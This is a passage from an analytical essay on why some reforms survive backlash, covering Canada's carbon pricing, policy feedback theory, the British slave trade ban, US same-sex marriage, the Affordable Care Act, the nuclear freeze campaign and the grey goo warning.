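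Many recipients did not know about the rebate. In mid-2019, just after the first payments, 55 percent of Ontarians and 75 percent of people in Saskatchewan knew they had received one. The average guess was C$149 in Ontario, compared with a true average of C$217, and C$268 in Saskatchewan, compared with C$444. The government paid the early rebates as a credit on income tax, which is easy to miss. It later switched to quarterly payments, but called them the "Climate Action Incentive Payment", which did not mention carbon or a rebate.

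Angus Reid Institute's *Raise, pause, abolish* (2024) compares polls from before and after the government renamed its carbon price rebate the Canada Carbon Rebate. The share of people in the covered provinces who were certain they had received a rebate rose from two in five in November 2023 to half in March 2024. Only 19 percent thought they came out ahead, and 44 percent thought they paid more than they got back.

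Better publicity for the rebate might not have saved the charge. In the March 2024 poll, three-quarters of people who thought they lost money wanted to abolish it, compared with 9 percent of those satisfied with their rebate. But people who already disliked the charge may have assumed they were losing money. In late 2019, researchers showed a random half of 605 people in Ontario and Saskatchewan a mock tax form with their household's actual rebate on it. Seeing the form did not change support for carbon pricing, and it made people, mainly Conservatives, less likely to believe that the rebate covered their costs. One form may have less effect than years of cheques, but the result suggests that party loyalty shaped how people interpreted the figures.

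### "Axe the tax"

Public support for carbon pricing held up for the first few years and then dropped quickly. Government surveys quoted in the OECD's *Exploring opportunities to increase Canadians awareness and understanding* put it at 65 percent in December 2021, 63 percent in December 2022 and 46 percent in October 2023. Inflation had made the cost of living the main political issue, and the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, was campaigning to "axe the tax". According to the Angus Reid Institute, the share of Canadians who named climate change among the country's top issues fell from 40 percent in 2019 to 22 percent in 2023. Because these changes overlapped, the polls can't show how much of the drop Poilievre caused. But the tax was scheduled to rise every April, which helped him by giving him a new increase to attack each year.

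The government also damaged its own case for the charge when it stopped collecting it on home heating oil, which households use mostly in the Atlantic provinces, while telling everyone else that the charge left most families better off. Saskatchewan responded by refusing to hand over the charge on home heating. By March 2024, all but one of the premiers whose provinces were under the federal charge were asking for a pause in the increases, and 40 percent of Canadians wanted to abolish the charge.

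Mark Carney replaced Justin Trudeau as Liberal leader and prime minister in March 2025. On his first day in office he ended the consumer carbon charge, effective 1 April. Canadian Accountant reported that he called himself a pragmatist who changes things that don't work. The Conservatives, who had built much of their platform around abolishing the charge, saw it end four weeks before they lost the election.

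### Why the industrial price survived

Carney kept Canada's carbon price for large industrial emitters. The government's stated reason was that, by independent estimates, it contributed more than any other policy to meeting the country's climate targets. It probably also survived because companies pay only for emissions above a benchmark for their industry. If a plant emits 100,000 tonnes, its benchmark is 90,000 and the price is C$95 a tonne, it pays C$950,000. That averages C$9.50 for each tonne it emits, but the plant still saves C$95 for every tonne it cuts. A plant that emits less than its benchmark earns credits it can sell, so some companies gain from the system. Drivers don't see the price at petrol stations. Provinces run many of these schemes themselves, and Alberta, the centre of the oil industry, has had one since 2007.

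The industrial carbon price is now much weaker than Ottawa had planned. In November 2025, ministers promised to strengthen industrial pricing in *Strengthening carbon markets* (Government of Canada, 2025). On 15 May 2026, they lowered the price schedule.

| Year | Earlier schedule, C$ per tonne | Industrial price since May 2026, C$ per tonne |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2026 | 110 | 95 |
| 2028 | 140 | 100 |
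| 2030 | 170 | 115 |
| 2035 | none set | 130 |
| 2040 | none set | 140 |

The change came with an agreement between Ottawa and Alberta that also advanced plans for an oil pipeline to the Pacific. The Prime Minister of Canada defended the change by saying the old system wasn't working, because an oversupply of cheap credits had let companies comply at far below the official price. His argument is reasonable, since an official price of C$170 does little if credits sell for C$17, as they did at their lowest in 2025. Alberta agreed to set a minimum credit price from 2030.

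But the agreement also loosened the benchmarks, which allows companies to build up more credits. According to The Canadian Press' *Alberta energy deal does little to reduce Canada’s emissions* (2026), the Canadian Climate Institute expects the new system to deliver mostly "paper compliance". Credits rose to C$40 when news of the deal leaked, then fell back to between C$30 and C$35 once the details were public. Traders apparently agreed with the institute, though a few weeks of prices aren't conclusive. Both governments also plan to guarantee future credit prices for some projects, which could move financial risk from companies to taxpayers, according to a report covered in Brezden's *New Canada-Alberta Carbon Capture Incentives Could Shift More Financial Risk to Taxpayers* (2026).

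### Losing before and after enactment

The ERA's opponents had an easier task than the opponents of carbon prices. They had to stop a few state legislatures from ratifying it, which they could do with the support of a minority of the country, while Abbott had to win a national election and then find votes in the Senate. As with the death penalty after *Furman*, opponents of the change could use support they already had in the states. Faster ratification would have helped the ERA more than extra popularity. Thirty states ratified it before its opponents were well organised, but only five more did so in the following eight years, although a majority of the public supported it throughout.

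Policy feedback, in which a law creates supporters who want to keep it, did not save the carbon prices in Canada and Australia. In Canada, most of the people who gained from the rebates did not believe they had. In Australia, the people who gained could keep their gains without the carbon price. Opponents' warnings about higher bills, however, were easy to check and partly true.

Canada's charge also shows that opponents can defeat a law without taking office. Poilievre never became prime minister, but he made the charge so politically damaging to defend that the party that created it had more to gain from abolishing it than he did.

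## Gains that survived backlash: the slave trade, same-sex marriage and the Affordable Care Act

Unlike the carbon prices in Australia and Canada, some gains have survived determined opponents. Britain banned its slave trade in 1807 and never reopened it, even though a reaction had kept abolitionists quiet for much of the previous 15 years. Same-sex couples can marry anywhere in the United States, although about 30 states once wrote bans into their constitutions. The Affordable Care Act (ACA) outlasted a Republican government that had promised to repeal it, but has since lost funding and enrollees.

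### How a policy creates its own defenders

In 1935 the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider wrote that "new policies create a new politics". Pierson (1993), in *When Effect Becomes Cause*, set out how this policy feedback might work. A policy can give people money or authority, and with it a reason to organise. After Congress made pensions for American Civil War veterans more generous, for example, the veterans became an organised lobby and demanded better ones. A policy can also change how people understand their interests and their place in society. Feedback can also help a policy's opponents. In the early 1970s, new regulations covering many industries at once led American companies with little else in common to form joint lobbies.

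Pierson's veterans each had a pension to protect. In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), Patashnik examined the harder case of reforms that help the general public a little at the expense of a well-organised group. He argues that these last when they destroy the arrangements that used to give the losers their way. When Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, it also arranged to abolish the board that had protected them from competition. Airlines then rebuilt their routes around hub airports, and new companies entered the market, so reversing deregulation would have been expensive for the industry itself. The tax reform of 1986 removed many loopholes but did not change how Congress wrote tax bills, and lobbyists gradually won new loopholes.

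Policy feedback often fails to build support for a law. Patashnik and Zelizer's *The Struggle to Remake Politics* (2013) lists several warning signs: benefits that arrive late, opponents who keep their institutional base, and a law that passes narrowly on party lines. Medicare, the health programme for the elderly, was running within a year of its passage in 1965. Social Security began collecting taxes in 1937 but was not due to pay pensions until 1942, and it became secure only after Congress made the payments earlier and more generous. In 1988 Congress added drug coverage to Medicare and charged the elderly for it. Opponents falsely claimed that everyone would pay the top premium of $800. According to the IBM Center for The Business of Government, the elderly also objected to paying immediately for benefits they would get later. Congress repealed the law about a year after passing it.

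The theory can easily become circular, because one can always find someone who benefits from a surviving law and credit them with entrenching it. Survival is also common. Patashnik and Zelizer cite research finding that a new federal spending programme has about a 1 percent chance of ending in each of its first ten years, so about 90 percent last a decade. A fair test would record how many people benefit from each law, and how much they have invested in it, before anyone tries to repeal it. It would count against the theory if laws with many beneficiaries fell as often as similar laws with few. It would also count against the theory if a law's only defenders were the people who had campaigned for it, because then the law wouldn't have created any new support.

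Nobody has run that test on a large scale. Pierson called the evidence illustrative in 1993, and 20 years later Patashnik and Zelizer quoted a colleague's complaint that researchers mostly pick cases where feedback occurred. Three famous gains that lasted can't fix this problem, but they can show which factors in the theory aren't necessary for a gain to last.

### The British slave trade

In the 1780s, British ships carried more enslaved Africans across the Atlantic than those of any other country. Twelve men, nine of them Quakers, formed a committee in London in 1787 to abolish the trade. One of them, Thomas Clarkson, travelled from port to port collecting evidence from sailors, and William Wilberforce led the campaign in Parliament. In 1788 Parliament received about 100 petitions against the trade. The one from Manchester had more than 10,000 signatures, in a town of perhaps 50,000 people.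 In 1792 Parliament received 519, with roughly 390,000 signatures, probably more than the number of eligible voters.

The House of Commons rejected abolition by 163 votes to 88 in 1791. In April 1792 Henry Dundas, the home secretary, proposed adding the word "gradually", and the Commons then voted for abolition by 230 to 85. It later set January 1796 as the date for abolition. Historians still argue about Dundas's motives. His defenders say immediate abolition had no chance, while his critics say he wanted delay. The House of Lords decided to hear the evidence for itself and never finished.

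The campaign then collapsed. In August 1791, enslaved people had revolted in Saint-Domingue, France's richest colony, and slave owners blamed abolitionists for encouraging them. France executed its king in January 1793 and declared war on Britain days later. Opponents could now present abolition as a French idea, especially since the revolutionaries had made Wilberforce an honorary citizen and Clarkson openly sympathised with them. Mass petitioning looked dangerous, and in 1795 Parliament restricted public meetings of more than 50 people. Clarkson had left the campaign in 1794, exhausted, and the London committee eventually stopped meeting for several years.

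The movement still came close to winning in Parliament. Wilberforce kept bringing the question back, and he lost by only 74 votes to 70 in 1796 and by four votes again in 1798. After the 1796 defeat, he complained in his diary that enough of his supporters had been at the opera to carry the bill. These margins suggest that the reaction had silenced the public campaign without persuading many members of Parliament to support the slave trade. The vote of 1792 also helped the movement, because many opponents had accepted that the trade should end some day and were arguing only about when.

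Several changes then worked in the abolitionists' favour. The union with Ireland in 1801 added 100 members to the Commons, many of them sympathetic. Napoleon restored slavery in France's colonies in 1802, so a patriot could now oppose both France and the slave trade. In 1806 James Stephen, a lawyer and Wilberforce's brother-in-law, devised a bill to stop British merchants supplying slaves to foreign and newly conquered colonies. Its supporters presented it as a way to weaken the enemy, and Wilberforce deliberately stayed in the background. The bill passed, and by some estimates it ended more than half of the British slave trade, though most members of Parliament had not realised it would.

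William Pitt, the prime minister, had spoken for abolition but never made it his government's policy. After he died in January 1806, his successor, Lord Grenville, introduced the full abolition bill himself in the House of Lords, where earlier measures had failed. In February 1807 the Commons backed it by 283 votes to 16. Pitt's death and a turn in the war had opened what Kingdon calls a policy window. The abolitionists could use it because they still had a spokesman in Parliament, 20 years of evidence and a drafted bill.

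The theory of feedback through beneficiaries doesn't explain well why Britain's 1807 ban on the slave trade lasted. The people who gained most were Africans, who had no voice in British politics, and the Act freed none of the hundreds of thousands already enslaved in Britain's colonies. An ordinary act of Parliament could have reopened the trade at any time. Patashnik's argument fits better. The merchants of Liverpool, who had sent out most of the slave ships, moved their money into other trades, and within a few years hardly any British firm needed the slave trade. Planters who could no longer import slaves had a reason to want foreign rivals to face the same ban. From 1808 the navy had ships on the African coast to enforce the Act.

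The movement's supporters also kept campaigning after they won. When British negotiators agreed in 1814 to let France resume its slave trade for five years, around 750,000 people signed petitions in protest. By then no British politician could safely propose reopening Britain's own trade, so both edges of the Overton window had moved.

The historian Eric Williams argued in 1944 that the sugar colonies were already in decline, so abolition cost little. If he was right, the ban survived because there was little demand left for the trade, and the case shows little about how political gains survive backlash. Seymour Drescher replied in 1977 that the trade was near its height when Parliament ended it, and most later research has supported him on that point.

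### Same-sex marriage

The campaign for same-sex marriage in the United States faced a national backlash before any same-sex couple had legally married there. In 1993 Hawaii's Supreme Court ruled that refusing marriage licences to same-sex couples was probably unconstitutional sex discrimination, and sent the case back for a trial. In 1996, before the trial court had ruled, Congress passed the Defense of Marriage Act, which barred the federal government from recognising same-sex marriages and let states ignore those from elsewhere. The House approved it by 342 votes to 67. In 1998 Hawaii's voters ended the case by letting their legislature restrict marriage to opposite-sex couples.

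Massachusetts became the first state to marry same-sex couples in May 2004, after a ruling by its highest court. Thirteen other states banned same-sex marriage in their constitutions that year, and by 2012 about 30 had done so. Opponents were trying to entrench their gain, because repealing a constitutional ban usually takes another statewide vote. The bans constrained state judges and legislators but not the US Supreme Court, which overrode them all in *Obergefell v. Hodges* in June 2015, by five votes to four.

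Opinion had changed a great deal by then. The table tracks answers to Gallup's question on whether same-sex marriages should be legally valid. Most of the figures come from Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026), and the 2006 figure comes from Axios' *Republican support for marriage equality, LGBTQ+ rights sinks* (2026).

| Year | Americans in favour | Legal position |
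| --- | --- | --- |
| 1996 | 27% | Congress passes the Defense of Marriage Act |
| 2006 | about 42% | Legal only in Massachusetts |
| 2015 | 60% | *Obergefell* follows a month after the poll |
| 2022 | 71% | Congress protects existing marriages |
| 2024 | 69% | No change |
| 2026 | 65% | No change |

Chief Justice John Roberts, who dissented in *Obergefell*, warned that by winning in court the movement had lost the chance to persuade its fellow citizens. National support still rose by 11 points over the next seven years, though Wheaton's comparison of states suggests it might have risen faster without the ruling. Since 2022 support has fallen by six points. Among Republicans it fell from 55 percent to 37 percent, its 2015 level, while among Democrats it stayed at 87 percent. Among independents it fell by six points to 67 percent, and because they are the largest group in Gallup's surveys,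 their smaller drop contributed a good deal to the national decline.

The Republican decline is unlikely to be about marriage alone. Over roughly the same years, the share of Republicans who thought gay or lesbian relations morally acceptable fell by 21 points, and the share who thought it acceptable to change one's gender fell from 22 percent to 5 percent. Gallup notes that conservative leaders were attacking diversity programmes at the time. Republicans may have been following those leaders, or the argument over transgender rights may have turned them against anything they associate with it. Some of the change could also come from people joining or leaving the party. Part of the support that same-sex marriage gained among Republicans over nearly 20 years has been lost in four, although no law on marriage changed against their wishes in that time.

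Same-sex marriage in the United States is now protected by both a Supreme Court ruling, *Obergefell v. Hodges*, and a federal statute. When the Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* in 2022, Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that the Court should reconsider *Obergefell* as well. Congress responded within six months with the Respect for Marriage Act, which passed the Senate by 61 to 36 with 12 Republican votes. The Act repealed the Defense of Marriage Act and requires the federal government and every state to recognise a marriage that was valid where it took place, but it doesn't require any state to issue licences to same-sex couples.

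That gap matters because most of the old bans are still on the books. *Here's where same-sex marriage would be banned without Obergefell* (Rubin, 2025) lists 24 states with both a constitutional and a statutory ban, three with only a constitutional ban and five with only a statutory one. If *Obergefell* were overturned, a same-sex couple in Texas could still marry in New Mexico, and Texas would have to recognise the marriage. Couples would lose the right to marry in their own state, but the loss would be much smaller than in 2004.

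Opponents of same-sex marriage haven't given up. Miller (2026), in *Obergefell v. Hodges Should Be Overturned*, calls the ruling one of the worst examples of judicial activism in modern history. The charge has some force, since five judges settled a question that voters in about 30 states had recently answered the other way. Supporters reply that constitutional rights exist to protect people from majorities. The Supreme Court declined to hear a challenge in 2025, which Axios took as a sign that the Court considers the matter settled. But declining one weak case doesn't bind the justices, and the right still depends on the votes of five of them.

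The main reason to expect same-sex marriage to last is that hundreds of thousands of same-sex couples have married. They own houses together, raise children and inherit from each other, and a state that refused new marriages would have to explain why existing ones still counted. When Congress passed the Defense of Marriage Act in 1996, no same-sex couples were legally married in the United States. Recognition of existing marriages therefore looks secure, but the right to marry in a conservative state looks less so.

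### The Affordable Care Act

By the theory's standards, the ACA was unlikely to survive. No Republican voted for the final bill in March 2010. Its main benefits, subsidised private insurance and a wider Medicaid (public insurance for people on low incomes), did not start until January 2014. In between, Republicans gained 63 seats in the House of Representatives, and they went on to vote dozens of times to repeal all or part of the law. The Supreme Court upheld most of it in 2012 but let states refuse the Medicaid expansion. Patashnik and Zelizer wrote in 2013 that the law was not fully consolidated, because many of its promised benefits were still invisible to ordinary Americans and its opponents refused to help fix its flaws.

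The Affordable Care Act's real test came in 2017, when Republicans held both houses of Congress and the presidency. The House passed a repeal bill by 217 to 213. The Senate could use a budget procedure that needed only a simple majority, but its last attempt failed by 49 votes to 51, after three Republicans joined the Democrats. By then about 20 million people had gained coverage, hospitals depended on the payments for their care, and some Republican governors who had expanded Medicaid lobbied to keep it. This is the feedback that Pierson described, and it made repeal hard enough to fail, but only narrowly. One more vote would have sent the bill forward, and John McCain, who cast the deciding vote against it, objected largely to how his party had drafted it.

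Gunn reports in *The ACA Just Keeps Getting More and More Popular* that 48 percent of Americans viewed the Affordable Care Act favourably while Congress was debating its repeal, the highest share in more than 60 polls since 2010. So the threat of losing the law's benefits raised its popularity above earlier levels, which three years of receiving them had not done. Polls by KFF, a health research organisation, have found more people in favour than against ever since. The share in favour was 55 percent in February 2020, according to The Fiscal Times' *Record Support for Obamacare* (2020), and 64 percent in September 2025.

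Part of the explanation may be that opponents of a benefit have to talk about it. In June 2010, seven in ten adults knew that the ACA stops insurers from refusing people because of their medical history. By February 2024, only 39 percent did, though two-thirds thought it very important to keep the rule, according to KFF's *5 Charts About Public Opinion on the Affordable Care Act* (2024). People had come to take the protection for granted, much as Canadians overlooked their carbon rebates, but debate over a repeal bill reminded Americans that the ACA provided it.

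Thermostatic opinion, the public's tendency to move against the government in power, would produce some of the same pattern. Approval of the ACA in Gallup's polling peaked at 55 percent in April 2017 and November 2020, according to NewsNation's *ACA approval hits new high*, and at 57 percent in November 2025, all while Donald Trump was president. But approval was still 54 percent in November 2024, near the end of Joe Biden's term, so most of the gain did not depend on an opponent of the law being president.

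Opponents have since found other ways to weaken the law. In July 2025 Republicans passed a budget law that cut Medicaid and required many adults who had gained coverage through the ACA to prove that they work. A larger fight followed over the enhanced tax credits, temporary extra subsidies for private insurance that Democrats had added during the COVID-19 pandemic. Democrats refused to fund the government without an extension, which led to the longest shutdown in US history. They did not get the extension, and the credits expired at the end of 2025.

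Republican voters' support for the credits fell as the fight went on. The polling firm SSRS found that 59 percent of them wanted the credits extended while Congress was negotiating over the spending bill. During the shutdown, a second SSRS poll (2025) put the figure at half. In January 2026, KFF (2026) found that only 37 percent thought Congress had been wrong to let the credits expire, and that the share of Republicans with a favourable view of the whole law had dropped from 36 to 22 percent in four months. KFF's question about the credits differed from the earlier ones, but the decline is what elite cues would produce. Two-thirds of the public still thought Congress had done the wrong thing.

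Without the credits, the average enrollee had to pay 114 percent more in premiums to keep the same plan, according to KFF's *ACA Marketplace Enrollment Is Down By 3 Million* (2026). About 19.2 million people had coverage through the ACA's marketplaces in February 2026, 13 percent fewer than a year earlier. The Trump administration attributed the drop to its measures against fraudulent enrolment. Cost looks like the bigger cause, because KFF's *How Has ACA Marketplace Enrollment Changed Across States in 2026?* (2026) shows enrolment falling in every state except New Mexico, the only one to replace the lost credits in full. Enrolment fell by 6 percent in states that run their own marketplaces and by 15 percent in those that use the federal one, but this difference is harder to interpret because some states in the first group partly replaced the credits and fraud may also vary between the two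 systems.

In August the administration cancelled the coverage of another 760,000 people, saying that their enrolments were unauthorised. *Big Win Sets Up Democrats To Intensify Probe of Trump's Obamacare Purge* (Appleby, 2026) describes an investigation by Senate Democrats, who will be able to subpoena documents once they take control of Congress in January 2027. Democrats have also promised to restore the credits. *ACA Subsidies Deadline* (Henderson, 2026) points out that the new Congress can't vote on this until after the deadline for January coverage. Trump could also veto the bill.

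Yet KFF expected few candidates to call for repeal in the midterms, though it had been a standard Republican promise a decade earlier (*After 16 Years, Partisans Still View the Affordable Care Act Very Differently*, 2026). Some preferred to blame the law for high prices. Repeal seems to have left the Overton window for most Republicans, but cuts to the law remain within it.

### Comparing the three

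In political science, a veto point is a stage at which somebody can block a change. The three gains differ a lot in how many veto points protect them, who benefits from them, and how closely each follows party lines.

| | Slave trade ban | Same-sex marriage | Affordable Care Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Visible beneficiaries at home | Almost none | Married couples in every state | Millions of insured people, and hospitals |
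| What a reversal would take | An ordinary act of Parliament | Five justices, then Congress to remove the 2022 protections | Both houses of Congress and the president |
| Party alignment | Supporters and opponents in all the main factions | Democrats nearly united, Republicans split | Divided by party from the start |
| Time | 19 years from the first mass petitions to the ban | 22 years from the Hawaii ruling to *Obergefell* | 7 years from enactment to the failed repeal |

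The slave trade ban had the fewest beneficiaries and the weakest legal protection of the three gains, yet it is the most secure. A gain can evidently last without support from voters who benefit from it if the industry that opposed it disappears. In both American cases, the opponents remained. *Obergefell* did not close any businesses, and the churches and conservative legal groups that opposed it kept their members and donors. The ACA worked through private insurers instead of replacing them, and the Republican Party remained as able to fight the law as before.

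Veto points favor whatever outcome follows if nobody acts, which is how they stopped the Equal Rights Amendment. In 2017 they protected the ACA, because its opponents had to pass a bill to repeal it. In 2025 they worked against the enhanced credits, which needed a new law to continue and expired even though 78 percent of the public wanted to extend them. Democrats had given the credits an end date partly to hold down their official cost, which helped the credits pass but made them easy to end. A movement is often better off accepting a smaller permanent gain than a larger one that expires.

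The effect of party alignment is harder to judge. Abolition had support across factions, which let it survive changes of government, and it could pass under Grenville partly because his rivals had also spoken for it. Only Democrats backed the ACA, but none of them defected in 2017, when a looser coalition might have traded parts of it away. One party's support seems to be enough to save the core of a law, but not to stop the other party from cutting it when in power. Support for same-sex marriage is moving from cross-party towards partisan. Twelve Republican senators voted to protect it in 2022, when 55 percent of their party's voters supported it, and fewer senators would probably do so now.

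Time helped each gain for a different reason. Over two decades of delay, abolitionists gained a drafted bill and a change of enemies. In the years after 2004, Americans could meet married same-sex couples, and in the three years before the 2017 vote, the ACA gained patients who could tell senators what they would lose. But opponents also keep fighting over time if they benefit from it. Sixteen years after the ACA passed, Republicans have mostly stopped promising to repeal it, and fewer of their voters like it than in 2025.

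## Two earlier warnings of technological catastrophe: the nuclear freeze and grey goo

Two warnings that a technology might one day kill almost everybody reached a wide public before warnings about AI did. People who give such warnings have much less evidence of harm to point to than British abolitionists, who could describe what was already happening on slave ships. In the early 1980s, millions of Americans who feared nuclear war supported a "freeze" on nuclear weapons. The campaign faded after politicians adopted much of its language without agreeing to a freeze. Around 2000, journalists and politicians took up the idea that tiny machines might copy themselves until they had consumed all life on Earth, a scenario known as grey goo. They lost interest after prominent scientists dismissed it.

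### The freeze campaign

Randall Forsberg, an arms researcher in Massachusetts, thought peace groups needed a single goal that most Americans could accept. Several groups already wanted the United States to stop building nuclear weapons whether or not the Soviet Union did. In April 1980, Forsberg's institute and three of these groups published her *Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race*, which asked both countries to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Because the freeze applied to both, opponents could not easily call it surrender. It also left the harder question of cutting existing arsenals for later.

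Wittner explains in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* that Forsberg planned to win over peace groups, then large organisations, then the general public, before entering electoral politics. Her supporters moved faster, putting the freeze on the ballot in western Massachusetts in November 1980. It won in 59 of the 62 towns that voted. Ronald Reagan won the presidency the same day, and Maar notes in *A Force to be Reckoned With* that the freeze carried 30 of the 33 communities in the region that voted for him.

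Reagan's officials then helped the campaign by talking about fighting and winning a nuclear war. In September 1981, 70 percent of Americans told Gallup that nuclear war was a real possibility (Cortright 2022, *Nuclear Anxieties, Then and Now*). On 12 June 1982, the campaign held a rally in New York that was probably the largest in American history up to then. The FBI estimated the crowd at about 500,000, while Wittner puts it at nearly a million. That autumn, the freeze was on the ballot in ten states and won in all but Arizona, though it got only 52 percent in California. Five polls in 1983 found average support of 72 percent, with 20 percent opposed.

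The referendums only asked officials to urge a freeze, so a yes vote didn't commit anyone to giving up a particular weapon. As with the Equal Rights Amendment, much of the support was for a principle.

### The charge of Soviet manipulation

The White House treated the campaign as a serious threat. Robert McFarlane, later Reagan's national security adviser, led a group from the CIA, the Pentagon and other agencies that sent officials around the country to argue against the freeze. Phyllis Schlafly, who had just defeated the Equal Rights Amendment, offered to help.

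In November 1982, Reagan told reporters there was "plenty of evidence" that foreign agents had helped instigate the movement, relying heavily on articles in *Reader's Digest*. Forsberg answered one of them in The Christian Science Monitor's *Reagan's remarks and a rebuttal*. The *Reader's Digest* article had suggested that the campaign began just after a 1981 speech in which the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev mentioned a freeze, but she had published her call for a freeze in 1980. The campaign had invited two Soviet speakers to its 1981 conference, and they were unenthusiastic about her proposal.

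The Soviets did try to influence the movement. The Reagan Library's *Soviet "Active Measures" and the Freeze 1983* (1983), a National Security Council file, contains testimony by Edward O'Malley, the FBI's head of counterintelligence, that KGB officers had asked their contacts in the peace movement to help plan demonstrations and hand out leaflets. But he would not attribute the turnout in New York to communist groups, and the chairman of the House Intelligence Committee said there was "no evidence" that the Soviets directed or manipulated the movement. Reagan had used real Soviet attempts at influence to make a misleading claim about why Americans were marching.

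The accusation doesn't seem to have reduced support for the freeze much, since the 1983 polls were almost the same as those of 1982. This looks more like elite-led mobilization than mass opinion backlash. In a Gallup poll that Maar cites, even evangelical Christians favoured the freeze by more than three to one. The preacher Jerry Falwell campaigned against it, but Billy Graham, a more famous evangelist, often spoke in its favour.

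### A weaker resolution

The House of Representatives came close to endorsing a freeze in August 1982, but voted 204 to 202 to substitute a call for arms reductions, according to Voteview's *97th Congress > House > Vote 590* (1982). In May 1983 it passed a non-binding freeze resolution, 278 to 149. Republicans had first won an amendment that would end the freeze if reductions did not follow within a period set by the negotiators, as NZPA-Reuter's *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts* reported. Mackay, in *The nuclear freeze resolution*, counted 42 hours of debate and quoted the House Republican leader, Bob Michel, as saying that "the pure 'freeze' has lost". In a statement published by the Reagan Library (1983), Reagan called the final text "greatly improved" but refused to support it. The Republican-controlled Senate rejected a similar resolution.

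Less than three weeks later, the House voted 239 to 186 to release money for the MX, a new missile with ten warheads (Voteview, *98th Congress > House > Vote 123*, 1983). The House has 435 members, so at least 82 must have voted for both the freeze and the missile. They could defend this because the freeze would start only when the Soviets agreed to it. But in December 1982, the House had voted to withhold production money for the MX, and The Christian Science Monitor's *On the MX, Congress follows public* said that neither house had voted against a nuclear weapon in living memory. By May 1983, members evidently thought they could safely endorse the freeze without having to act on it.

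### How the White House absorbed the movement

The sociologist David Meyer wrote a book about the freeze, *A Winter of Discontent* (1990), and has since argued that movements like it decline because the authorities partly respond to them. In *How to Save the World*, he objects to Anthony Downs's idea that the public simply loses interest. Officials absorb a movement when they adopt its language without its main demand. A simple slogan brings together people who want different things. Some freeze supporters wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, while others would have settled for serious arms talks and a calmer president. Once officials offer talks and calmer speeches, the second group has less reason to march, and the coalition becomes hard to hold together.

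Maar found White House memos from 1982 that describe this as a strategy. James Cicconi, an aide to the chief of staff, argued that the administration would not co-opt any significant part of the movement unless it adopted "freeze language". Another official, Red Cavaney, advised against deriding people whose beliefs might have moral roots. That April, Reagan began saying that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and he told protesters, "I'm with you." When nearly 100 million people watched the television film *The Day After* in November 1983, his staff presented Reagan's policies as the way to prevent a nuclear war and did not dispute the film's picture of one.

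Reagan's most ambitious response was the Strategic Defense Initiative of March 1983, a research programme on shooting down missiles from space. It let him promise safety from nuclear weapons without agreeing to stop building them. The physicist Edward Teller had recommended this kind of technology to him in 1982 as an answer to the freeze, but answering the freeze may not have been Reagan's own motive. In *Nuclear Abolitionism, the Strategic Defense Initiative, and the 1987 Intermediate Nuclear Forces Treaty*, Fischer argues that Reagan sincerely hoped to make nuclear weapons obsolete and wanted to share the technology with the Soviets, which horrified his advisers.

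In 1984 the Democratic platform endorsed the freeze, but Reagan won 49 of the 50 states. The Democratic candidate, Walter Mondale, had not made arms control a defining issue, and by then Reagan also sounded like a peace candidate. If about 70 percent of Americans supported the freeze, tens of millions of those supporters must have voted for Reagan, who opposed it.

Historians and campaigners disagree about how much of the movement survived. NuclearBan.US, a disarmament group with no obvious reason to belittle the freeze campaign, says the campaign lost most of its activists after the election and had not changed US nuclear policy at all. Cortright, who directed the disarmament group SANE at the time, says SANE's membership kept growing and lobbying helped to cut the planned number of MX missiles from 200 to 50. Both accounts can be largely right, because the freeze campaign faded while groups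 with narrower goals and experienced lobbyists kept winning concessions.

### The dispute over the 1987 treaty

In December 1987, Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated both countries' land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Wittner calls the disarmament agreements of these years an important victory for the freeze and other antinuclear movements. In *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, Wittner quotes George H. W. Bush, Reagan's vice president and successor, as saying in 1992 that "We didn't listen to the nuclear freeze crowd" and crediting "peace through strength".

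The dates don't fit the claim that the American campaign produced the treaty. Reagan proposed its basic terms, the "zero option", in November 1981, before the freeze had become a national force. Under this proposal, NATO would cancel the new missiles it planned to put in Europe if the Soviets dismantled theirs. Fischer adds that Reagan had drafted a letter to Brezhnev earlier that year about a world without nuclear weapons, but his secretary of state, Alexander Haig, talked him out of sending it.

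Protest in Western Europe fits the dates better. History News Network quotes Reagan recalling that Haig wanted talks soon, partly because support for unilateral disarmament was growing in West Germany and elsewhere. But the talks failed, the American missiles arrived in late 1983, and the Soviets accepted the zero option only under Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985.

According to the historian Stephan Kieninger, George Shultz, Reagan's second secretary of state, thought an arms buildup had to come before the treaty. This is the best argument against the movement's claim to credit. A freeze in 1982 would have left the Soviet missiles in place and the United States with no comparable missiles in Europe to trade for them. But Gorbachev and other former Soviet officials denied that American strength had intimidated them, and Fischer says the Kremlin already wanted to end the arms race. Gorbachev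 also said he had incorporated the demands of antiwar organisations into his thinking, though he had reasons to flatter Western audiences.

Meyer warns that officials seldom credit protesters, so officials' memoirs probably understate a movement's influence. That makes Reagan's remark to Shultz in the autumn of 1983 unusually good evidence of such influence. Reagan said that "if things get hotter and hotter and arms control remains an issue", he might go to the Soviet leader and propose getting rid of all nuclear weapons. He seems to have already believed in abolishing them, and public pressure gave him a reason to act on that belief against the advice of nearly everyone around him. The movements probably made a treaty somewhat more likely, but it is hard to see one being signed without Gorbachev.

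### Grey goo

The American engineer Eric Drexler introduced grey goo to the public in *Engines of Creation* (1986), a book that mostly promoted the technology behind it. He imagined "assemblers", molecular machines that would build objects by putting reactive molecules exactly where they were needed. An assembler could also build another assembler. In Drexler's example, each takes 1,000 seconds to make a copy, so the number doubles 36 times in ten hours:

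2³⁶ ≈ 68.7 billion

The self-replicating machines Drexler described would weigh more than the Earth in less than two days if they didn't run out of raw materials first. He warned that replicators able to feed on natural materials might outcompete plants and bacteria and destroy the biosphere within days. He wanted people to develop the technology carefully rather than ban it.

The warning reached a much larger audience in April 2000, when *Wired* published Bill Joy's essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". Joy was the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, a large computer company, which made him hard to dismiss as an enemy of technology. He argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics were in some ways more dangerous than nuclear weapons, because their products could copy themselves and small groups could make them without rare materials. He proposed "relinquishment", meaning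 that scientists should give up some lines of research.

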